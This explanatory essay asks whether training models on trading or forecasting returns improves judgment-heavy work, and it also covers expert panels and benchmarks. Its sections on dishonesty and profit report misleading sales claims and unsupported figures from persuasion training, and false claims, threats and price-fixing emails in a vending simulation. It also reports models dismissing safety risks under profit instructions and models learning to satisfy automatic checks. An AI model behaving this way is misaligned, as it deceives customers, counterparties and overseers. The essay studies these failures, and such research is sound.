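In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, letting it do its own research. At several dates before each event, the model searches an archive of news published by then, reads articles, runs calculations and gives probabilities. On 230 later events, its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5% and its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer equal probability would have scored 0.771.

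To find out what had improved, Ye and colleagues tested the original and trained models with the articles each had collected and with each other's. The original model scored 0.702 with its own articles and 0.686 with the trained model's (lower is better). The trained model scored 0.642 with the original model's articles and 0.628 with its own. About four-fifths of the total gain of 0.074 therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities, and about a fifth from finding better evidence. Two models from other companies, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also forecast slightly better with the trained model's articles. Better evidence could also help someone writing a policy memo, but Ye and colleagues tested it only on forecasts.

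They also trained the same GLM model with the recipe of Chandak and colleagues, which supplies the evidence during training and doesn't reward searching. In the new setting, where the model needed to search, it used its search and calculation tools less than before, making 8.3 calls per forecast instead of 12.4. Its Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the 230 events, a change within the margin of error, and improved on a second set.

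A technical choice in the training can also damage calibration without affecting accuracy. The common method divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Ye and colleagues proved that with forecasts this shifts the probability that training aims for:

shifted probability of outcome k ∝ true probability of k / spread of scores when k occurs

If an event has a true probability of 80% and the model's forecasts cluster near 80%, a small change in the forecast changes the Brier score four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. The spread of scores is therefore four times as large when it doesn't happen. Dividing each outcome's probability by its relative spread gives 0.8 / 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 / 4 = 0.05, which makes the target about 94%. In experiments, dividing by the standard deviation did make the model overconfident, but it picked the right answer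 about as often as before, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the damage.

Training can improve a model's forecasts without making them profitable to bet on. On a geometric average, the trained model still gave the outcome that occurred only about two-thirds of the probability that Polymarket bettors gave it. Anyone who bet on its forecasts there would probably have lost money.

### Models trained on returns

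Several projects have trained language models on market results, but their published tests cover only finance. Sun and colleagues tested their model on choosing Chinese or American shares, and measured returns, risk, and an AI judge's rating of how well the model's written reasons fitted the evidence. *FinWorld* (2025) describes a two-stage method that trains a model first on financial reasoning questions and then on the returns from its own trades. A gain in general reasoning after both stages could come from the questions, so a test of the trading stage's effect would have to compare the model just before and just after that stage.

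Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, come closest to the memo. Their model writes a structured investment case before rating a share on a five-step scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Training had three stages:

1. The model learned to organise an investment case into sections.
2. It learned to support its claims with quotations and sources.
3. It learned to give ratings that matched later price movements, adjusted for volatility.

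In the first two stages, the model imitates examples by other models and earns rewards for structure and citations. This training might well help with a policy memo, but market results enter only in the third stage. Xiao and colleagues report better risk-adjusted returns on six shares and exchange-traded funds. If their model also wrote better memos, the first two stages alone might explain the improvement.

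Without a direct test, some people compare finished models. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) compared models' trading returns with their scores on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chat answers. The correlation was 0.054 for shares and −0.38 for Polymarket, and success in one market did not predict success in the other. Noise could hide a real link, as in HKU Business School's currency trial, but these figures give little support for judging a model's other abilities by its trading record.

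Some trading loops don't change the model's weights. In *QuantAgent* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), one model proposes trading signals, another reviews them, and backtest results go into a knowledge base that both consult next time. Deleting the knowledge base would remove what the system had learned. The procedure can still be applied to a new subject. Kvasiuk and colleagues used MadEvolve on three problems in cosmology before using it on Bitcoin. In both subjects the loop had a number to optimise, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go.

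### Dishonesty learned from sales, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each text. One training method made the model imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both versions. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

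After training with text feedback, the models won 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons with their untrained versions. GPT-4o then checked the texts for problems, and the table gives the percentage in which it found one.

| Task | Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misleading claims | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections | Populist language | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
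| Elections | Figures absent from the source | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media | Figures absent from the source | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. The largest increase, 188.6%, was in Qwen's social media posts with unsupported figures, which went from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose 14%, from about 23 to about 27, but the checker's own results varied by more than that between runs.

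The trade-off was less neat than El and Zou's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from imitation training and the second from text feedback. The election figures combine results from two different models. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while winning hardly any more customers, so some of the change may be a side effect of the training itself. They could have checked this by training another copy on randomly chosen pitches.

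The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with facts such as age and income, misleading sales claims still rose by 18% on average and populist language by 19%. The number of unsupported figures in election statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 6%. Unsupported figures include true ones that are missing from the source.

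The trained Llama model's persuasive skill carried over to people. Human participants preferred its pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its result with the simulated audience. Nobody tested whether the dishonesty carried over to other tasks, because each model was checked only on the task it had trained on. El and Zou cite research by Betley and colleagues, which found that training on a narrow set of unsafe examples made models behave badly on other tasks. Those examples were deliberately unsafe, whereas only a few percent of these sales pitches were misleading.

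A model that only places orders in an anonymous market cannot raise its returns by writing a misleading explanation. A trading agent that negotiates, advises clients or reports to investors has a stronger incentive to mislead.

### Profit and honesty in simulated businesses

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. They studied Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which competing models run vending machines for a year and are scored on profit. The models set prices, buy stock and email each other. Their instructions are to seek profit, and neither allow nor forbid deception.

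Of 2,583 emails, 12.6% contained false factual claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. False claims were the most common, and Li and colleagues could check many of them against the simulation's records of stock and transactions. Such an email multiplied the odds of a similar reply by 1.65, and running low on stock multiplied the odds of sending one by 1.58.

More profitable models were not reliably more dishonest. But with only 13 models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.55 to be distinguishable from chance, so a moderate link could easily have been missed. The emails show how models behave in a competitive business, but the models were not being trained on their profits, so the effect of a self-improvement loop that keeps whatever earned the most has yet to be measured.

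A single instruction to pursue profit can also change a model's judgment. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models by having them review documents from a fictional manufacturer. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below a reporting threshold. Adding a paragraph that made profit the primary objective raised the share of reviews that dismissed such risks by 6.8 percentage points and lowered the share that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models nearly always mentioned the risk in their reasoning, but with the added paragraph they more often found a financial argument for dismissing it. A congestion-charge memo with this fault would mention the residents who stand to lose and then play down their losses.

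### Would a rule or a second score prevent it?

Rules in the prompt have a poor record of preventing these failures, though a developer could also add a second score for honesty. El and Zou told their models to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts of the article, and the rates in the table rose anyway. In a follow-up with four models, So's profit instruction raised dismissive reviews by 8.3 points, and an instruction to pursue both profit and safety raised them by 6.4. The standard error of each figure is about 3.3 points, so adding safety to the instruction had no clear benefit. An instruction to pursue only safety produced almost no change. Three of the eight models in the main experiment, including Claude Haiku 4.5, hardly reacted to the profit instruction, so a model's earlier training can protect it. Whether that protection survives further training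 on profit is unknown.

Adding a second score to the reward can work well when the quality it measures can be checked. Chandak and colleagues got poor calibration when they rewarded only correct answers. Adding a Brier-type score fixed this and also gave the best accuracy. Both parts of that reward can be checked against recorded outcomes.

No such record exists of whether reasoning is honest, so Sun and colleagues use an AI judge to rate it, and report fewer invented justifications. Their formula scales profits by the judge's rating, but a badly argued trade still scores higher than a perfectly argued one whenever it earns more than three times as much, which will often happen by luck in a noisy market. A model can also satisfy the judge with a plausible argument that played no part in its decision.

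A second score cannot cover bad behaviour that the developer failed to anticipate. El and Zou suggest running their checks during training but accept that a fixed set will miss some kinds of bad behaviour. Adding a second score is still better than training on profit alone, provided the developer also tests for faults that neither score measures.

### Which abilities have moved

The table separates changes after training from the effects of instructions and competition, which cannot show what a loop teaches.

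| Source of training | Ability | Change | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended forecasts, Brier-type score | Calibration | Better | Factual and exam questions |
| Yes-or-no forecasts | Open-ended forecasting | Very little | New forecasts |
| Forecasts with search | Finding evidence | Slightly better | New forecasts |
| Forecasts with supplied evidence | Use of research tools | Less | New forecasts |
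| Approval of a simulated audience | Persuasion | Better | Human shoppers |
| Approval of a simulated audience | Honesty and restraint | Mostly worse, from low rates | The trained tasks |
| Trading returns | Writing, advice or honesty outside finance | Unknown | No known test |

Calibration is the only entry in which forecasting practice improved a different kind of work, and the improvement depended on a reward that most trading loops lack. A developer who has retrained a model on returns can partly fill the empty last row within a day by giving the old and new versions the same few hundred factual questions, asking for a probability with each answer, and comparing their calibration.

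## Scoring work on which experts disagree

A developer can use factual questions to test whether training on returns changed a model's calibration, but not whether the model now writes better memos. To judge the memos, the developer needs people who can tell better memos from worse ones, and some idea of how often those people are right.

### A panel to judge the memo

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a self-improvement loop trained on trading profit improved a model's memos on congestion charges. If the developer asks only which memo is better, judges may each apply their own standard, so the developer should ask a narrower question, such as which memo would better prepare a council member to vote. It also helps to ask about the memo's forecast separately from its treatment of people who would lose out, because training on profit could improve one and harm the other.

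The judges should be people with relevant experience and no stake in the result, such as transport economists or former council officials. They shouldn't know which version of the model wrote which memo, so the developer gives both versions the same brief, removes any sign of origin from the memos and randomises their order.

Each judge then works alone and picks the better memo in each pair. This avoids a problem with marks out of five, where one judge's 4 may be another's 3. Several judges should see the same pairs so that the developer can measure how far they agree. They can discuss their choices later, but the developer must keep the original choices, because judgments made after discussion are no longer independent. A few control pairs, such as a memo and a copy with a planted arithmetic error, will show whether the judges are reading carefully.

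The result is the share of pairs that the new version wins. If it wins 57 out of 100, the standard error is about five points, so the two versions could still be equally good.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who toss coins will agree on half the pairs. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. When the two memos in each pair are in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so judges who agree on 75% of pairs have a kappa of 0.5.

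Chance agreement is higher when one answer is much more common. Suppose two analysts each mark 90% of news articles as irrelevant. If they chose at random at that rate, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the articles. An observed agreement of 90% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.44. For larger panels with gaps in the data, researchers use related measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to alpha in finance.

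Judges with the same training can share a mistake, so a high kappa doesn't prove that they are right. When kappa is low, less can be learned from any score. If competent judges agree on only 55% of pairs, one judge's choice is a very poor predictor of another's, and even a large improvement in the memos may barely change the result.

### From agreement to accuracy

Now suppose that one memo in each pair really is better, and that experts identify it 85% of the time. A model makes the same choices and agrees with the experts 60% of the time. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and p is the model's true accuracy, then

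agreement = 0.85p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.70p

p = (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.70, or about 64%

The model is more accurate than 60% because some of its disagreements with the experts are the experts' mistakes. Even a perfect model would agree with them only 85% of the time. Dividing by 0.70 also widens the margin of error from 10 points either way to about 14.

A developer usually has to estimate the 85% from how often the experts agree with each other. Two experts who are each right with probability a, and whose errors are independent, will agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². For a = 0.85, this is 74.5%, so a developer who observes about 75% agreement can infer an accuracy of about 85%.

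Label errors also make improvements harder to detect. If the new version writes the better memo in 60% of pairs, experts who are right 85% of the time will prefer the new version's memo in only 57% (0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15). Its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 7, so the developer needs about twice as many pairs to detect it. Using three experts per pair would help, because their majority would be right 94% of the time if their errors were independent.

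### When the correction fails

The experts' and the model's errors often won't be independent, because a confident, well-organised memo can mislead both. A model that is right only half the time, but shares 12.5 of the 15 errors that the experts make in every 100 pairs, will agree with them 60% of the time, and the formula will put its accuracy at 64%. For a model that copied the experts exactly, the formula would give 121%. An estimate above 100% is therefore a useful warning of shared errors, but smaller amounts of shared error can inflate the estimate without pushing it past 100%.

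The correction also fails when experts do little better than guess. If their accuracy is 55%, the same 60% agreement produces an estimate of 150%.

The worst failure occurs when there is no correct answer for the labels to match. Suppose 85% of a panel prefer a memo that puts shorter journeys first, and 15% prefer one that puts the cost to poorer drivers first. The minority haven't made a mistake, so although the formula would still return 64%, that figure wouldn't measure the model's accuracy. The developer should then report each group's results separately. If a new version wins 70% of pairs among judges who care most about journey times and 45% among those who care most about cost, it has changed its emphasis, which a single average would hide.

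### What divides the experts

Most soft work mixes mistakes with differences in values. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured the mixture for proposals in AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, did the scoring. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The discussion transcripts give these reasons for disagreement:

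| Reason | Share | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer writing |
| One did not know of earlier work | 9% | Reading that work |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% | Perhaps running the study |
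| Different weights on importance, novelty and tractability | 21% | No fact |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear text or missing knowledge, which fits the idea that experts disagree because some of them get a fact wrong. At least a fifth were over questions that had no correct answer.

Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched that of someone outside the pair only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% when the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues credit both discussion and the confidence filter, but discussion did not raise agreement without the filter, since agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterwards. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but each stage had fewer than 80 comparisons, so the rise could be chance. Requiring a gap of at least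 two points on the five-point scale made a clearer difference, adding another 15 percentage points.

The final benchmark has 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals, in which a strongly confident researcher saw a gap of that size. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time, a kappa of 0.54. For this estimate, they drew each proposal's score at random from one of the researchers outside the discussion. A stricter comparison, using only pairs in which the same outside researcher scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. Both figures are for clear cases, and on a typical pair the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance. A developer who reports high agreement from a panel should therefore say how many pairs were excluded to get it.

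### Models on the same proposals

The highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The others scored between about 41% and the high 50s, all within the range that guessing could produce. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so the order of the models means little.

Noisy labels don't explain why Fable 5 trailed the researchers. If the researchers' 77% reflects agreement between two equally accurate people who make errors independently, each is right about 87% of the time. Correcting for label errors then raises Fable 5 from 60% to 64% and the researchers from 77% to 87%, so the gap grows from 17 points to 23.

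A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models had not. One of the benchmark's authors agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 did little reasoning and had no web search. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest, so the benchmark may understate what a model could do with more time and better tools.

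The same author was unsure whether good judgment in research with measurable results would carry over to research without them. The author argued that models would probably be much stronger by now if practice on even one hard-to-verify benchmark transferred well to others. The argument is reasonable but indirect, since it depends on how hard developers have already tried.

### Research judgment with a measurable result

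Some of what people call research taste can be scored by its results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gives a model a fixed research problem and lets it design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carries out. If the experiments reach an expert's result with half the computing, the model is scored as having twice the expert's taste. On eight tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

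Its predecessor Opus 5 scored near chance on the safety proposals. One would expect this contrast if training on measurable results mostly improves judgment that can be measured. But the comparison is between different model versions on different tasks. In TasteVal the problem is fixed and the model sees the result of each experiment before designing the next, whereas a model judging a proposal gets no feedback.

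In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar split within political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This is a reason for a trading developer to score the parts of a memo separately. A loop might make a model better at testing the effects of a congestion charge but not at identifying which effects the council should care about.

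Another way to avoid expert disagreement is to use a public record as a proxy for quality. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* describes TastyBench, which ranks papers by how fast they gather citations, so nobody has to judge them. But fashionable topics and famous authors also attract citations, so a model could score well by predicting popularity rather than quality.

### Soft tasks inside finance

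A developer doesn't have to leave finance to find work that depends on judgment. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (2026) presents a study by researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater, who tested models on six reading tasks from an investor's day. Three are about relevance:

- whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional
- whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are going
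- whether a research document helps answer an investor's question

In the rest, the model separates boilerplate from new material in documents and emails, usually by finding exactly where one ends and the other begins. The judgments of Bridgewater's investors count as the right answers. For example, they marked an article about President Trump's threat of new tariffs on China as relevant and one about his insistence that Greenland is his as irrelevant. They found such choices easy to make but hard to explain.

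| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leading models, with a one-line statement of each task | About 50% |
| Leading models, with instructions written by experts | Mid-70s |
| Best leading model | 78.2% |
| What investors require before relying on a system | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B after standard reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B after the full training method | 84.7% |

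The starting score of about 50% was better than guessing, although the article calls it a coin flip. A guess would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never when the task is finding an exact point in a document, so guessing would average well below 50% across the six tasks.

Better instructions added about 25 points, which suggests that much of the early failure came from instructions that didn't explain what the investors wanted. A small company's stock market listing is financial news, but it matters little to investors who study whole economies. The models did better once they could label such an article "relevant but uninteresting". A test of a trading loop should therefore give both the old and new versions the best available instructions. Otherwise, a model that has only learned what the task requires will appear to have gained judgment.

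After training on expert labels, the model scored above the 80% bar and made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best leading model. The researchers had first bought labels from non-experts, but many were wrong. To save experts' time, they trained a model on those labels and asked experts to review only the items where the model disagreed with the label. This is an efficient way to find wrong labels, but it misses any that the model learned to repeat.

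The study doesn't report how often two Bridgewater investors agree. The trained model matches their labels about as well as a colleague would if they agree 85% of the time, but it is still far behind if they agree 98% of the time. The labels also reflect one firm's taste. That is a sensible target for Bridgewater, which published the study and wants to build an artificial investor that can match its human investors at everything they do, but it is a narrower standard for someone who wants evidence of general judgment.

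These tasks would be a good test of whether training on returns transfers to nearby work. A developer could test a model on them before and after that training, and compare the gain with the gain from training on expert labels. Training on the labels raised the Qwen model's score by 39.9 points. If training on returns raised the same model's score by 8 points, the transfer ratio would be 0.2. Bridgewater trained on investors' labels, not returns, so it didn't measure this ratio. If a self-improvement loop makes a model better at trading but no better at recognising important financial news, it is unlikely to have made the model better at advising a city. Success on these tasks would be weaker evidence for broad transfer than failure would be against it, because the tasks are still about finance.

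### AI judges in place of experts

Panels are slow and expensive, so developers often ask a language model to choose between outputs. These judges showed two faults when comparing the safety proposals. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to the research question. Despite instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, their explanations relied on this 42% of the time when both proposals addressed the same one. Hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared a question.

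This fault may account for most of Fable 5's poor result. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. Random guessing would have got about nine, so the model probably had a consistent preference that the researchers didn't share.

Showing an AI judge examples of experts' choices does not reliably help. Baig and colleagues found that the examples helped some models but not others, and that models often used them to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

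Length, style and a preference for the judge's own writing can also distort the results. Simple tests can detect each bias:

| Possible bias | Test |
|---|---|
| Order | Show every pair both ways round and count how often the verdict changes |
| Length | Pad a memo with sentences that add nothing, and see whether the padded copy wins |
| Style | Present the same content as plain paragraphs and with headings and bold type |
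| The brief | Hide it, and see whether the verdicts move towards the experts' |
| Own output | Compare the verdicts with those of experts and of judges from other developers |

An AI judge's bias toward its own model's output is the hardest bias to establish, because the judge may prefer that model's memos when they are in fact better. Suppose experts prefer those memos in 50% of pairs, an unrelated AI judge in 52%, and the model's own judge in 62%. The extra 10 to 12 points are then probably due to bias.

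In the maths and chat experiments by Yin and colleagues, a Gemini judge scored the chat-trained Qwen model far lower than a Qwen judge did. The Qwen judge may have favoured a model from its own family, or the Gemini judge may have been better at spotting weak answers. Asking experts to judge a few hundred of the same pairs would help show which explanation is right.

Comparing two versions of one model removes some of the favouritism, because both are from the same family. It doesn't remove the effects of length or style, which training can change without improving the content. A developer can still use an AI judge to score thousands of memos, but should keep sending a random sample to the human panel. A judge that agreed with experts about the old version's memos may not agree with them about the new version's, especially if the loop has used that judge's score as its reward.

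## Comparing progress on checkable and judgment-heavy tasks

The most capable commercial models offer a natural experiment. Developers have trained them heavily on mathematics, code and other work that a program can mark, on a far larger scale than in the experiments on small models. If this training improves judgment, the models' judgment should have improved along with their coding. But the experiment has no control group, because nobody has built an equally large model with the same training minus the checkable tasks.

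### Progress on work a program can mark

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress on software work by "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and security, then fits a curve to each model's success rate against how long the tasks took the professionals. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. A five-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster.

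In January, after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so a moderate change in the tasks, with mostly the same models, cut the estimate by a fifth. The choice of tasks alone can therefore be expected to produce differences of that size between the trend on checkable tasks and the trend on judgment.

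METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a program can apply. When METR's researchers instead assessed agents' work as a whole, performance dropped substantially. This comparison changes little besides the scoring, and it suggests that models have partly learned to satisfy the automatic check. But a stricter standard would probably lower human professionals' scores too, so the drop overstates the weakness specific to models.

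METR also found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at different levels. A model can therefore be far behind in one kind of work and still improve at it just as quickly.

### Judgment in METR's November update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of public models. The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that the older tasks had become too easy. METR had warned in May that it could not reliably use them to measure horizons above 16 hours.

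METR's update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at judgment than at coding. In one new task, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

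Designing an evaluation is similar to scoring a memo, since the designer has to decide what would count as success. But a model could improve a great deal without raising the count of useful designs, which would be zero whether all the designs were worthless or several were borderline. To detect that improvement, METR's staff would have to rank designs by successive models against each other.

The philosophy result is ambiguous for a different reason. If the standard was agreement with human scorers, people may have an advantage because they share assumptions with the scorers that the models don't. Both results show where models stand at only one date, so they can't show how fast judgment has been improving.

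### Finding a new idea

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test a harder kind of judgment. An agent has to discover a machine-learning technique that is new to it and as good as one from a recent human paper it has never seen. The first technique agents had to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. If the human technique raised a score from 50 to 60, for instance, the best agent would have reached 51.5.

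InnovationEval is checkable in the sense that its result is exact. But agents must use judgment to decide what to try, and they get a score only after an expensive experiment. Agents that do well when they can try hundreds of small edits, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, may do badly when they can run only a few large experiments.

The human standard is also strict, because Epoch AI picked a technique that had already worked, and most research ideas don't. Other human researchers with the same budget and no knowledge of the paper might also have fallen well short. Without their results, the 15% can't be treated as a gap between models and people. The test also covers only one innovation so far.

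In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to write down their main research questions. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

The researchers spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and found where things went wrong. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. Their own automated reviews identified many of the problems that the experts later raised, but the agents added caveats and carried on.

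The agents could have good ideas and recognise faults but did not change course, which is a more specific failure than a general lack of judgment. They also broke strict limits on paper length and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A program could check for both problems, so a developer might fix them with the kind of training that already works. The evidence comes from two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

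Sherburn's TasteVal fixes the research problem and lets the model choose the experiments. Among 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, the computing multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). But Sherburn also measured progress by the models' final scores and found no change of pace, with a doubling every 14.6 months throughout.

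The two measures can disagree because extra computing brings diminishing returns. Suppose an expert's score rises by 10 points with the first doubling of computing, 5 with the second and 2.5 with the third. Near the top, a model needs to gain only 2.5 points to match the effect of a doubling, whereas lower down it needs 10. Steady gains in the score therefore appear as accelerating gains in the multiplier. TasteVal is good evidence that models have become better at designing experiments with measurable results, but the apparent acceleration depends on which measure is used.

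Sherburn's 3.0 months is the time it takes to halve the computing power a model needs, while METR's 89 days is the time it takes to double the length of the tasks a model can do. Because they measure different things, the similarity of the two figures does not show that judgment and coding are improving together.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, tracks the work that the company's researchers give to agents. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones.

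The rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Task | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
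| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

In these figures, success rates don't consistently rise or fall with how easy the work is to check. Agents do worst on the software that runs a model, even though developers can test and time it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. Communication has the highest rate even though it relies most on judgment. Those tasks may be easier or shorter, or flawed messages may be counted as successes more often than faulty code is.

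The low rate for building evaluation environments fits METR's result on designing evaluations, but it could reflect difficult programming as much as poor judgment. The overall rise is also uncertain because, as iXBT reports, researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures understate the agents' progress if researchers began to hand over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to delegate the jobs agents do well.

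OpenAI's staff still think they are better than the agents at choosing which ideas to test. Researchers in post-training and safety said people came up with all the main ideas behind the company's latest models, although the models helped carry them out. Some researchers in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, had developed solutions with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another believed that people were better at judging ideas but doubted that this would last. These opinions are useful evidence of how the agents compare with people now, but people are bad at judging how fast a rival to their own skill is improving.

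The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues from such company data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. After an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give a figure 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Part of the difference arises because METR measures task length by timing people who are new to a project. By one estimate that Naam cites, an expert may be up to ten times as fast, which would still leave a factor of about three.

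Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than forecasts implied. This is compatible with fast progress on long tasks. A METR-style curve through OpenAI's two length bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. It gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. A curve through two points is very rough, but these estimates suggest that agents learned to finish more of the long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

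The company data therefore show a gap between tidy tests and messy work. This differs from a gap between checkable and judgment-heavy work, because a messy task can still have a definite answer, such as whether a training run started.

### Why a gap in level proves little

Suppose that independent experts compare a model's work with a professional's in two subjects. Over two years, the share of comparisons that the newest model wins changes as follows:

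| | Two years ago | Now | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 20% | 80% | 60 | 2.8 |
| Policy memos | 5% | 35% | 30 | 2.3 |

The gap between code and memos has tripled, from 15 points to 45, but the memos also improved a great deal. They started lower, and on the log-odds scale they improved by more than four-fifths as much as the code did. The present figures alone don't show this improvement, so they aren't enough to conclude that progress in coding did nothing for memos.

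The opposite conclusion would be just as hasty, because memo scores may have risen for reasons other than practice at code. Developers also train models directly on judgment-heavy tasks, using human preferences, expert-written examples and AI judges. They add new training text, enlarge the models and let them reason for longer. Any of these could have produced the whole 30-point gain, in which case transfer from code would be zero or even negative. We can't tell whether transfer was positive, zero or negative from the current gap between the two scores or from the fact that both rose.

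### What the disputants expect

In Anthropic's 2026 account of self-improvement, the fuzzier skills improve along with the rest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, explains the reasoning behind this kind of bet, which he attributes to the leading labs generally. Training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of settings should teach a model to keep making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. That persistence would help with almost any long task, including those nobody can score.

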